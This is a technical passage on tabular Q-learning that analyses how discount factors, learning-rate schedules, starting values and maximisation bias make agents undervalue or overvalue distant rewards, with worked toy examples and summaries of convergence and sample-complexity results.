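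A learner without a model does not know M either. Allamigeon and colleagues note that estimating the probabilities from counts naturally gives a denominator. With 1,000 samples of each state-action pair, M is up to 1,000, and with 10,000 it can be ten times larger. More data therefore makes the bound weaker. The bound applies to the estimated MDP, which may have a different threshold from the real one.

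The bounds are therefore of little use for picking γ in practice. They do show that the number of states alone is almost no guide to a sufficient γ. The walk has more states than the gamble but needs an effective horizon about a billion times shorter.

A discount factor above the threshold may also be the wrong choice. If the gambling agent runs for a million steps, it will almost certainly pay at nearly every step and win nothing. A designer with that target horizon should want the agent to wait, but such a discount factor would make gambling the optimal policy.

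A more practical approach is to train at several effective horizons, each double the last, and score every resulting policy by its undiscounted reward over the target horizon. In the 20-step example with a target of 1,000 steps, the policy from γ = 0.85 scores 100 and the one from γ = 0.9 scores 980, so the designer can pick the better policy without knowing the threshold. The comparison also shows when a higher γ makes the policy worse, as it does between 0.2 and 0.4 in the three-action example. It cannot reveal a better policy that none of the training runs found. Average-reward learning avoids the choice of γ, but it optimises for an unlimited future, which is the wrong objective for a designer with a million steps in the gamble.

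## How the learning rate delays the arrival of distant reward

A discount factor above the threshold makes the patient policy optimal, but an agent whose estimates lag can still prefer near reward, as the warehouse cart did until its fourth trip down the corridor. Two toy problems, a chain and a loop, are simple enough that the length of the delay can be calculated directly.

### A reward moves back one step per episode

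Consider a chain of states with one action in each. Every transition pays nothing except the last, which pays 1 and ends the episode. All entries start at zero, and the agent updates each of them once per episode, in the order in which it passes through the chain. Let Qₖ(n) be the entry after k episodes for a pair with n further steps to go, so that n = 0 is the last pair. Then:

Qₖ(0) = (1 − α) Qₖ₋₁(0) + α

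Qₖ(n) = (1 − α) Qₖ₋₁(n) + αγ Qₖ₋₁(n − 1)

The second equation uses the neighbour's entry from the previous episode, because the agent updates each pair before it reaches the next one.

Now take k independent trials, each with a chance α of success, and let Pₖ(m) be the probability of at least m successes. There are two ways to get them. Either the last trial fails and the earlier ones already contain m successes, or it succeeds and the earlier ones contain at least m − 1:

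Pₖ(m) = (1 − α) Pₖ₋₁(m) + α Pₖ₋₁(m − 1)

Apart from the factor γ, this is the same recursion, so:

Qₖ(n) = γⁿ × (probability of at least n + 1 successes in k trials)

The factor γⁿ is the true value of the pair, and the probability is the share of that value the agent has learned so far. For the warehouse cart, with three transitions and α = 0.5, the share is 1/8 after three trips and 5/16 after four. Multiplying these shares by the true value of 8.1 gives the entries of 1.0 and 2.5 from the first section.

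For a reward 20 transitions away, the shares are:

| Trips down the chain | Share learned, α = 0.1 | Share learned, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.1, the share passes one half after 197 trips. Getting 20 successes takes 20/α = 200 trials on average, so the delay is roughly the number of transitions divided by the learning rate. The entry at the start of the chain stays close to zero for most of that time, then rises fairly quickly. After 100 trips it has reached only 0.2% of its correct value, although the agent has collected the reward 100 times and the last few entries in the chain are almost correct.

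The agent may also go down the chain in only a small fraction of episodes. If a near reward at the start looks better, an agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 enters the chain in one episode out of 20. The 197 trips then take about 3,900 episodes, even if nothing diverts the agent on the way.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) derive the first term of this formula in *RUDDER*, a paper on learning from delayed rewards. With initial values of zero and no discounting, the first trace of the reward to reach a pair with i further steps to go has size αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. They conclude that Q-learning, SARSA and related methods need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. But the size of the first trace doesn't establish this. In the chain, the first trace is 10⁻²⁰, yet the entry reaches half its true value after 197 trips, or about 3,900 single updates. They say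 that a fixed path is an easier case and that they are concerned with agents whose routes vary at random. Their proof, though, calculates only the first trace and leaves out the later updates, which contribute most of the entry's value in the chain.

When α is low, updating in forward order causes only a small part of the delay. If the agent stored each episode and updated the chain from the end backwards, the formula would count successes in k + n trials instead of k. Half strength would then come after 178 trips instead of 197, but at α = 1 it would come after one trip instead of 20. A rate of 1 would be ideal in this chain, where nothing is random, but each update then discards the previous estimate, so the agent can't average over random outcomes. Methods that pass a reward back several steps at once, such as n-step returns and eligibility traces, also shorten the delay.

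### A learning rate of 1/t

Distance is not the only cause of delay. Suppose a state has one action, which pays 1 and leads straight back to the same state. The reward is never more than one step away, and the true value is V* = 1/(1 − γ). The agent starts with an estimate of zero and updates it at every step:

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + αₜ (1 + γVₜ₋₁ − Vₜ₋₁)

Because 1 = (1 − γ)V*, the bracket equals (1 − γ)(V* − Vₜ₋₁). The target is therefore only slightly better than the estimate, and an update that closes a fraction αₜ of the gap to the target closes only (1 − γ)αₜ of the true error:

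error after t updates = (1 − (1 − γ)αₜ) × error after t − 1 updates

A common default is αₜ = 1/t, which makes the estimate the plain average of all the targets. It satisfies the standard conditions for convergence, and it is the best way to average independent measurements of a fixed quantity. But each target here depends on the estimate at the time. The early targets are much too low, and they stay in the average permanently.

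Multiplying the factors 1 − (1 − γ)/i for i from 1 to t gives the share of the initial error that remains. The logarithm of the product is about −(1 − γ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), and the sum in brackets grows like ln t. The error therefore shrinks as:

t^−(1 − γ)

The exact product contains a factor that tends to 1/Γ(γ), where Γ is the gamma function. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 0.994. After a million updates, about 87% of the initial error remains, so the estimate is about 13 when the true value is 100. The agent needs about 10²⁰⁰ updates to reduce the error to 1%.

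Ryzhov, Frazier and Powell (2014), in *A New Optimal Stepsize For Approximate Dynamic Programming*, studied this one-state problem and proved bounds on the estimate from both sides. The lower one is:

Vₜ ≥ V* (1 − (t + 1)^−(1 − γ))

From the upper one they find that an error of 1% takes at least 10⁸ updates once γ is above 0.8 and at least 10¹⁹ once it is above 0.9. The exact numbers, from the product above, are higher:

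| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Updates until the error is 1%, rate 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3,200 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 million |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.7 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 10²⁰⁰ |

Ryzhov and colleagues conclude that people should almost never use this rate for such problems. Their example has no randomness and no decisions, and they expect noise to make matters worse.

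### Choosing 20 over 99

Because the estimate updates slowly, the agent can choose the wrong action. Suppose the agent starts in a state with two actions. One gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode. The other gives no immediate reward and leads into the loop, where the agent receives 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, entering the loop is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, almost five times the immediate reward.

With a learning rate of 1/t, the first update of an entry replaces it completely, so the agent values the immediate reward at exactly 20 after a single try. After a million updates in the loop, it values entering the loop at 13.3 at most, so it takes the immediate reward. The value of entering the loop exceeds 20 only after about 3.5 billion updates, compared with 226 when the loop uses a constant rate of 0.1.

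Solving this MDP exactly at γ = 0.99 would show that the discount factor is not the cause. A designer who skipped that check might raise γ, which would hardly help. At γ = 0.999, the loop's true value is 1,000, but the agent's estimate after a million updates is still only 14.3. Even with no discounting, the estimate would be 14.4.

The same limit applies to all these figures. When the reward is 1 per step, no update can raise the estimate by more than αₜ, so an estimate that starts at zero cannot exceed the sum of the learning rates so far. For 1/t, this sum is about 14.4 after a million updates and about 21 after a billion. The sum acts as a second horizon. A discount factor of γ = 0.999 implies an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, but after a million updates at rate 1/t, the agent values the loop as if the reward lasted for about 14 steps.

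### Faster schedules and what they cost

The error recursion works for any schedule. When the individual factors are close to 1, the share of the initial error that remains is about:

exp( −(1 − γ) × sum of the learning rates )

For the error to fall to 1%, the exponent must reach ln 100, or about 4.6, so the learning rates must add up to 4.6 times the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 that sum is about 460, which takes 4,600 updates at a constant rate of 0.1.

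The table compares five schedules for the loop at γ = 0.99. For the last column, the reward varies at random around its mean of 1, with standard deviation σ. The column gives the standard deviation of the estimate by the time the estimate's average is within 1% of the true value, using a variance formula that Ryzhov and colleagues derive for the one-state problem.

| Learning rate at update t | Estimate after 10,000 updates (true value 100) | Updates until the average error is 1% | Spread of the estimate at that point |
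|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 4,600 | 2.2σ |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | 99.0 | 9,900 | 1.0σ |
| t^−0.6 | 62 | about 470,000 | 0.16σ |
| t^−0.8 | 24 | about 7 billion | 0.02σ |
| 1/t | 9.3 | about 10²⁰⁰ | 0.01σ |

The constant rate is the fastest, but its spread of 2.2σ never shrinks, however long training lasts. If σ = 1, the estimate fluctuates by about 2 units around 100. This does no harm when the alternatives are worth 20 and 99. But in the 20-step walk, the values of staying and walking differed by only 0.022 at γ = 0.9, so much less noise would be enough to reverse the choice repeatedly.

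A lower constant rate reduces the spread but takes longer. Chen and colleagues construct an MDP in which an agent that makes T updates at a constant rate of at most 4/((1 − γ)T) still undervalues one state by at least 3/(4e⁸(1 − γ)) at the end. This guaranteed undervaluation grows in proportion to the effective horizon, but it is tiny, at about 0.025 for a state worth 75 when γ = 0.99. The undervaluation in the loop is much larger. With 10,000 updates at γ = 0.99, a constant rate of 0.01 is well below Chen and colleagues' threshold, and it leaves the loop's value at 63 instead of 100.

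A single constant learning rate may not suit every entry in the table. Ryzhov and colleagues give the example of an inventory of spare parts, where a popular part stays on the shelf for a few days and a rarely needed one for hundreds of days. A small learning rate works very badly for the rarely needed part, and a large one doesn't smooth out enough noise for the popular part. A learner with one constant rate could therefore end up short-sighted about some decisions and not others.

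The rate 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) fixes the weakness of 1/t with little extra work, since the designer already knows γ. At γ = 0.99 it equals 100/(100 + t), so it stays above one half for the first 100 updates and later behaves like 100/t. In the loop, the factors that shrink the error at each update telescope, and the share of the initial error that remains after t updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t). The estimate is the total reward so far divided by 1 + (1 − γ)t, so every reward counts equally and the noise averages out.

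*Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) proves that this rescaled rate works for tabular Q-learning in general, if the agent can sample every state-action pair at every iteration. The number of iterations required grows only polynomially with the effective horizon. One term of the bound is the initial error times the effective horizon, divided by the tolerated error η. For the loop, with an initial error of 100 and η = 1, that term is 10,000, close to the 9,900 in the table. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) gives a similar bound on the mean squared error, in which the part due to the starting values falls as 1/T² and the part due to noise falls roughly as 1/T.

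### Polynomial and exponential delay

The schedules t^−0.6 and t^−0.8 have the form 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) compares rates of this form with 1/t for general MDPs. It proves that with 1/t^ω, the time to converge grows polynomially with the effective horizon. With 1/t, its bound grows exponentially, and a simple example shows that this growth is caused by the learning rate, not a loose proof.

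In the loop, the first T learning rates of the form 1/t^ω add up to about T^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω) when ω is below 1. For this sum to reach 4.6 effective horizons, T has to grow like the effective horizon raised to the power 1/(1 − ω), which is 2.5 for ω = 0.6, 5 for ω = 0.8 and 10 for ω = 0.9. The power grows without limit as ω approaches 1. At ω = 1 the sum grows only logarithmically with T, so T has to grow exponentially with the effective horizon.

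Even with polynomial growth, the number of updates needed can be far too large. With ω = 0.8, reducing the error to 1% takes about 100,000 updates at γ = 0.9 and 7 billion at γ = 0.99. With ω = 0.9, it takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.99. A designer who picks such a schedule because of the theorem may therefore still have a short-sighted policy after any realistic training run. A lower ω makes the estimate catch up sooner but leaves more noise in it, so the best choice depends on how random the rewards and transitions are.

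Some summaries shorten the bound for a learning rate of 1/t to a factor of 2^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. In the loop, that many updates only halve the error, and each further halving multiplies the number of updates by the same factor.

A recent alternative lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over a training run of fixed length. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) compares this schedule with others on a four-by-four grid at γ = 0.99. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes, and the leading constant of every schedule varied from 0.1 to 0.9. Rates proportional to t^−0.55 earned the least reward over the first 100 episodes. Constant rates did well at first, but larger constant rates led to a growing bias over the last 1,000 episodes. The linear schedule, and variants that use the second or third power of the remaining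 time, did about as well as constant rates early on and still converged.

A learning rate that falls linearly from 0.1 to zero averages 0.05, so it needs about 9,200 updates to reach an error of 1%, twice as many as a constant rate of 0.1. In return, the estimates end with a spread of 1.2σ instead of 2.2σ. However, the designer has to fix the length of training in advance. If the run is too short for the sum of the rates to reach several effective horizons, the agent stops learning while its estimates are still too low.

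### Several states and uneven visits

Real tables have many entries, and the agent visits some of them far more often than others. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, had already studied this case for a rate of one divided by the number of visits to the pair. The result assumes that the agent samples state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution. If γ is above 1/2, the error eventually falls at least as fast as:

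t^−R(1 − γ), provided that R(1 − γ) is below 1/2

Here t counts all steps, and R is the visit probability of the least-visited pair divided by that of the most-visited pair. When the agent visits all pairs equally often, R = 1 and the exponent is the same as in the loop.

Uneven visits make this guarantee much weaker. Suppose the agent takes one of a state's two actions 95% of the time and the other 5%, as with ε = 0.1. Then R is at most 1/19. At γ = 0.99 the exponent is about 0.0005, and under the formula, reducing the error to 1% could take up to 10³⁸⁰⁰ steps.

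The true delay is probably shorter than the bound suggests. Szepesvári notes that the bound isn't strict and that a more complicated definition of R could make it strict. A calculation also suggests that R exaggerates the effect of rare visits. If the agent visits a pair with probability p per step, it has made about pt visits after t steps, so the learning rate at the next visit is about 1/(pt). The expected learning rate per step is p × 1/(pt) = 1/t, which doesn't depend on p. Rare visits then make an entry noisier and delay when it starts to improve, but they don't lower the exponent.

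The cancellation depends on each pair having its own counter. If every pair instead uses a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the total number of steps so far, the expected rate per step is only p/n. The exponent is then smaller for pairs the agent rarely visits, and an agent with a large table learns extremely slowly.

Devraj and Meyn (2017), in *Fastest Convergence for Q-Learning*, prove that with this shared counter, the mean squared error multiplied by n goes to infinity whenever γ is at least 1/2, if the optimal policy is unique, the agent keeps visiting every pair, and the value of the next state is random. Q-learning still converges, but the typical error shrinks more slowly than the 1/√n expected from averaging.

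One test of this used a graph with six nodes and 18 state-action pairs. The agent chooses an edge and follows it with probability 0.8; otherwise it moves to a random neighbour. Heading for the goal node earns a reward of 100, one edge carries a penalty of 100, most other moves carry a penalty of 5, and staying at a node other than the goal has a reward of zero. With γ = 0.8 and a learning rate of 1/n, the estimates were still far from the true values after many millions of samples, although the effective horizon is only five steps.

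The obvious remedy is to multiply the rate by a constant g. In the loop, a rate of g/t changes the exponent from 1 − γ to g(1 − γ). The exponent must exceed 1/2 for the error to shrink at least as fast as noise averages out, so g must exceed 1/(2(1 − γ)). *Zap Q-Learning With Nonlinear Function Approximation* (2019) gives the same condition for tabular Q-learning. The threshold is 2.5 at γ = 0.8 and 50 at γ = 0.99. In the six-node problem, Devraj and Meyn found that g had to exceed about 45 and 900 at these values of γ. Both thresholds are 18 times as large, as expected if a shared counter spreads the learning over 18 pairs. The threshold of 45 also implies that, with g = 1 and γ = 0.8, the slowest part of the error falls only as n^(−1/90), leaving about 86% of it after a million steps.

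Raising g to 70 keeps the learning rate above 1 for the first 69 steps, so an update can move an entry far past its target. At γ = 0.8, more than half of Devraj and Meyn's 1,000 runs overestimated one entry by more than 10,000 after a million steps, when its true value was about 500. Capping the entries at 1,000 solved this at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.99, the results were unacceptable for every g, with or without a cap. Raising g to correct short-horizon bias may therefore leave estimates far too high instead of too low. The rescaled rate 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) avoids the overshoot because it never exceeds 1.

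### Starting values

All the agents so far undervalued the distant reward because their tables started at zero, below the true values. A slow learning rate preserves the table's initial values and doesn't inherently favour near reward.

Bootstrapping makes those starting values last much longer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that, if the targets are fixed apart from noise, the starting value keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n updates. At α = 0.1, this falls to 1% after 44 updates. In the loop at γ = 0.99, the target also contains the old estimate, so the weight is (1 − α(1 − γ))ⁿ and takes 4,600 updates to fall to 1%. With a learning rate of 1/t, the first update replaces the old entry completely, but the target that replaces it includes 99% of the old value.

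An agent whose value estimates start at zero is slow to learn about delayed harm, just as it is slow to learn about delayed reward. Suppose the loop gives a reward of −1 per step instead of 1, entering it gives an immediate reward of 20, and the alternative gives nothing. The true value of entering is 20 − 99 = −79. But after a million updates in the loop with a learning rate of 1/t, the agent values the loop at only −13.4. It therefore values entering at 6.7 or more, and enters because the alternative is worth zero.

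An agent that undervalues a late reward avoids it and gathers little evidence that could correct the mistake, whereas an agent that overlooks late harm gathers evidence quickly, but does so by repeatedly causing the harm. Suppose an agent can either end the episode immediately for a reward of 0 or enter a chain of 20 transitions, where the first gives a reward of 1 and the last gives −10. At γ = 0.99, the chain is worth −7.3. With α = 0.1 and all values initialized to zero, the agent goes down the chain about 150 times before its estimate of the chain's value turns negative. If training stops after 100 episodes, the final policy still leads to the harm every time.

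Optimistic starting values reverse the bias. If the estimate for the rewarding loop starts at 200, the agent still values the loop at 187 after a million updates at rate 1/t, and it values entering the loop at about 185. It now correctly chooses the loop over an immediate reward of 20, but it also wrongly chooses the loop over an immediate reward of 120. In the loop that gives a reward of −1 per step, the same optimistic start would hide the harm even more than a starting value of zero does.

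Low starting values have the opposite effect. If the values start at −100, the agent values the costly loop correctly from the beginning, but it still values the paying loop at −73 after a million updates. A designer who is mainly worried about late harm may accept that loss of reward. Otherwise, the learning rates have to add up to several effective horizons, so that the starting values no longer determine what the agent does.

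## What convergence theorems guarantee, and what a long horizon costs

Convergence theorems give conditions under which every entry of the table approaches its correct value as training continues forever. Finite-sample bounds limit how much training is needed to get close to those values, an amount that depends heavily on the effective horizon.

### The Q-learning theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges. Over the next two years Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, and separately Tsitsiklis, tied the result to stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy samples. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, every entry converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-value if:

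- the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often;
- the learning rates that each entry receives add up to infinity;
- the squares of those rates add up to a finite number.

The condition on the sum lets an entry move any distance from its starting value. Rates of 1/t² violate it because they sum to only about 1.64. In the rewarding loop at γ = 0.99, an estimate that starts at zero could never exceed 1.64 with these rates, although the true value is 100. The condition on the squares makes the noise die out. A constant rate of 0.1 meets the first condition but not the second. Rates of 1/t^ω meet both when ω is above 1/2 and at most 1. That range includes 1/t, which can need 10²⁰⁰ updates, so meeting the conditions does not show that a training run was long enough.

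The convergence theorems require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with safe training outside a simulator. For example, if a cart has a fixed chance of tipping into a stairwell each time it takes a ramp, and it takes the ramp infinitely often, it will tip with probability 1.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) point out in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2* that the early convergence proofs assume each state-action pair's learning rate is set by its own visit counter, which practitioners rarely use. But the proofs allow almost any way of choosing actions, including ε-greedy choice with a constant ε if the random actions keep reaching every state.

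### Why the table converges

The proof rests on the same fact that makes value iteration work. Let TQ be the table that one sweep of value iteration produces from a table Q. For any two tables:

largest difference between TQ₁ and TQ₂ ≤ γ × largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂

If two tables differ by at most D, their best entries in any state also differ by at most D. Averaging over possible next states cannot increase this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. The optimal table Q* satisfies TQ* = Q*, so a sweep brings any other table closer to it.

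Q-learning makes a noisy, partial version of this sweep, one entry at a time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ (TQ)(s, a) + noise ]

The noise comes from sampling one next state instead of averaging over all of them, and its mean is zero given everything that happened before. If no entry is wrong by more than D from some point on, the expected targets are wrong by at most γD. As the old estimate loses its weight and the noise averages out, each entry's error eventually falls to at most slightly more than γD and stays there. Once this holds for every entry, the same argument applies with the smaller bound, and repeating it shows that the errors shrink to zero.

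A first value of D always exists. Chen and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every table entry starts between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), no update can take an entry outside that range.

By the same argument, learning takes longer when the horizon is long. Reducing the error to 1% takes at least 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, and the entry that the agent updates least often determines how long each round takes.

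### SARSA needs exploration to fade

SARSA's target uses the next action the agent takes, so its average equals (TQ)(s, a) only if that action has the highest estimated value. Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári proved in 2000 that SARSA converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent still takes every action in every state infinitely often but its choices become greedy in the limit. The conditions on the learning rates stay the same.

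The schedule ε = 1/n works, where n counts the visits to the current state. With two actions, the agent then tries the worse-looking one with probability 1/(2n) at visit n. These probabilities add up to infinity, but so slowly that the agent makes only about seven such tries in the first million visits. With ε = 1/n², the expected number of tries is 0.82 over an endless run, so exploration stops too early.

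If ε stays at 0.1, SARSA's values reflect the reward lost to future exploration. At γ = 0.9, the warehouse cart's entry for *far* then settles near 7.3 instead of 8.1.

### The limit is optimal only for the chosen γ

The discount factor is part of T, so it also determines Q*. This is why a Q-learning agent that meets every convergence condition still learns to stay in the 20-step walk at γ = 0.85.

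Longer training can remove a preference for sooner rewards that comes from initial values or slow learning. But it makes a preference that comes from the discount factor γ more consistent, because it removes the noise that might have led the agent to act against that preference by accident. The fact that values have stopped changing is therefore not evidence against short-horizon bias.

### How many samples a longer horizon needs

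Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how the cost of Q-learning grows with the effective horizon. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that supplies one random transition for every state-action pair at each iteration. To bring every entry within η of its optimal value with high probability, Q-learning needs a number of samples on the order of:

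|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ η²)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. The best earlier bounds had a fifth power of the effective horizon. The fourth power in this bound cannot be lowered for ordinary Q-learning, because Li and colleagues construct a four-state MDP in which it needs about 1/((1 − γ)⁴η²) iterations, whether the learning rate is constant or follows the rescaled schedule.

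With the best possible method, the number of samples needed grows with only the third power of the effective horizon. One way to achieve this is to estimate the transition probabilities from counts and then solve the estimated MDP exactly. This requires storing a model.

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the effective horizon by 10, but how many more samples are needed depends on how the designer measures accuracy. For a fixed error η, Q-learning needs 10⁴ times as many samples. If the designer instead tolerates an error equal to a fraction r of the largest possible value, then η = r/(1 − γ), and the formula becomes |S||A|/((1 − γ)²r²).

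| Tolerated error | η at γ = 0.9 | η at γ = 0.99 | Increase for Q-learning | Increase for the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 2% of the largest possible value | 0.2 | 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

The second row depends on a recent extension by Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues proved their upper bound only for η up to 1, which excludes an error of 2. Chen and colleagues extend it to any η up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Their lower bound for all methods holds for errors below 1/32 of the largest possible value, or about 3%, so it covers the 2% in the table. The lower bound for Q-learning also holds when r is small enough, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it's unclear whether 2% is small enough.

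For choosing actions, neither way of fixing the error is quite right. The useful standard is the difference between the Q-values of the competing actions, which itself depends on γ. In the 20-step walk this difference is γ²⁰ − 0.1. If the tolerated error is half the difference, the formula gives:

| γ | Difference between walking and staying | Samples needed, relative to γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 1 |
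| 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 0.88 | 60,000 |

The formula gives the smallest sample count at a discount factor near 0.94, a little above the threshold of 0.891. Just above the threshold, the values of the two actions are too close to tell apart. Far above it, the difference between them has almost stopped growing while the fourth power keeps rising. The formula describes the worst MDP of a given size, and the walk is deterministic, so it would need far fewer samples in practice. But the trade-off is a reason not to set γ as close to 1 as possible.

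### Learning from one continuous run

Most agents cannot sample every pair at will. For an agent that learns from a single run under a fixed behaviour policy, Chen and colleagues give a bound in which 1/μ replaces |S||A|. Here μ is the long-run share of steps that go to the least-visited pair:

1/(μ(1 − γ)⁴η²) + t_mix/(μ(1 − γ))

This version holds for η up to 1. The mixing time t_mix measures how many steps it takes before the starting state has little effect on where the agent is. It matters mainly at the beginning of the run. If the agent spends 1% of its steps in some state and takes one of the actions there 5% of the time, that state-action pair accounts for one step in 2,000. The main term is then at least 2,000/((1 − γ)⁴η²), and μ can be far smaller for states that random actions rarely reach.

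An ε-greedy agent's behaviour policy changes as its Q-table changes. Liu and colleagues prove a convergence rate for a similar agent that needs no visit counters. With probability ε, their agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). The result requires that an agent acting uniformly at random can get from any state to any other. With a learning rate proportional to t^−0.8, the mean squared error of the table's worst entry falls almost as fast as t^−0.6.

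The proof requires choice probabilities that change smoothly with the table, but an ε-greedy agent's probabilities can jump after a tiny update. An ε-greedy agent and a smooth one can behave very differently when action values are close. In the 20-step walk at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent with correct values walks 95% of the time, and the smooth agent 50.5%. The theorem also does not specify its constants, so it does not show how training time grows with the effective horizon.

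### How the maximum overvalues distant outcomes

Q-learning's extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the maximum in its target. If two actions are both worth zero and their estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, each estimate is correct on average, but their maximum is +0.5 on average. An agent that bootstraps from the maximum passes this error back to earlier states.

The MDP in Li and colleagues' lower bound isolates the effect. In one state, two identical actions each give a reward of 1. After either action, the agent stays in that state with probability p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ) and otherwise moves permanently to a state with zero reward. Each action has a value of 3/(4(1 − γ)), which is 75 at γ = 0.99.

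A rough calculation on this MDP gives the fourth power:

1. A drop is rare but costs the whole remaining value, so the variance of one sampled target is on the order of 1/(1 − γ).
2. With a constant learning rate α, the gap between the two entries fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √(α/(1 − γ)).
3. The maximum adds part of this gap to every target. Because each target feeds the next, the total effect is about 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or √α/(1 − γ)^1.5.
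4. Keeping this bias below η requires a learning rate of about (1 − γ)³η².
5. Forgetting the starting values takes about 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates, which is now 1/((1 − γ)⁴η²).

When each state has only one action, the update doesn't maximize over actions, so it avoids the overestimation bias that maximizing causes. Li and colleagues prove that a sample size that scales with the third power of the effective horizon is then enough.

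If we treat the fluctuations as normally distributed, a learning rate of 0.0001 leaves an upward bias of about 0.03 on a value of 7.5 at γ = 0.9, and about 1.3 on a value of 75 at γ = 0.99. This bias can make the agent choose the worse action. Suppose that in an earlier state the agent can either take a certain reward of 75 or move, with no immediate reward, to the state with the two identical actions. At γ = 0.99 the move is worth 74.25, but the agent estimates its value at about 75.5 and takes it. This mistake is the opposite of short-horizon bias, because the agent gives up a certain near reward for uncertain later ones.

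Overestimation is a larger problem than underestimation once the starting values no longer have much effect. To show this, Chen and colleagues compare Q-learning with an imaginary learner that sees the same samples but always bootstraps from the optimal action. Taking the maximum never gives a lower target, so Q-learning's estimates are never below that learner's. Their bound on the downward error is therefore √(1 − γ) times their bound on the upward error, or a tenth of it at γ = 0.99. Early in training, low starting values can still outweigh this effect and make the agent short-sighted.

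Double Q-learning reduces the upward bias by keeping two tables, one to pick the next action and the other to estimate its value. When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had proved that it needs fewer samples than standard Q-learning.

### Constant and falling learning rates

Even without a maximum, a constant learning rate leaves a permanent spread in the estimate, as in the rewarding loop. If the reward has standard deviation σ, that spread is about:

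σ √( α / (2(1 − γ)) )

At α = 0.1, the fluctuations grow from 0.7σ at γ = 0.9 to 2.2σ at γ = 0.99. Averaging the table over many updates would smooth them out but leave the upward bias from the maximum. To reduce both errors to η in the worst case, the designer has to use the rate of about (1 − γ)³η² from the calculation above. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same η then requires dividing the rate by 1,000.

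A learning rate that falls linearly to zero over the run avoids the permanent error. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) proves that the error remaining after n iterations has a part due to starting values, which shrinks exponentially in n, and a part due to noise, which shrinks as n^−1/4. Under a schedule of t^−0.8, the starting-value error shrinks more slowly, as exp(−c t^0.2) for some constant c, but the noise error shrinks faster, as t^−0.4. By these bounds, halving the noise error takes 16 times as many updates under the linear schedule and about 6 times as many under t^−0.8. Making the learning rate proportional to a higher power of the remaining fraction of the run makes the noise error shrink at a rate closer to n^−1/2.

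The same analysis gives a sample bound for the linear schedule that grows as (1 − γ)^−6 η^−4. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at a fixed error η multiplies this bound by a million, compared with 10,000 for the schedules that Li and colleagues studied. If the error is instead fixed relative to the largest possible value, both bounds grow by a factor of 100. The sixth power may overstate how many samples are needed, because the proof allows unbounded rewards and there is no matching lower bound.

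The theorem also requires a small initial learning rate, below about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The runs on the four-by-four grid used initial rates from 0.1 to 0.9, so the theorem does not cover their good results. For the initial rates it does cover, the bound on the starting error takes at least about 360,000 iterations to fall to 1%.

### From errors in values to a worse policy

An accurate table is only useful if it leads to good actions. Suppose every entry is within η of its optimal value, and the agent always takes the best-looking action. If it picks a instead of the optimal action a*, its estimate for a must be at least as high as its estimate for a*. Each estimate can be wrong by η, so:

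Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a) ≤ 2η

This is the loss from a single wrong action followed by optimal behaviour. But the agent may make a similar mistake at every later step. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ 2η + γL, and therefore:

L ≤ 2η/(1 − γ)

In the 20-step walk, the loss can equal this bound. At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.0108 in opposite directions are just enough to make staying look as good as walking. The bound on the loss is 2 × 0.0108/0.1 = 0.216. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever and lose 1.216 − 1 = 0.216.

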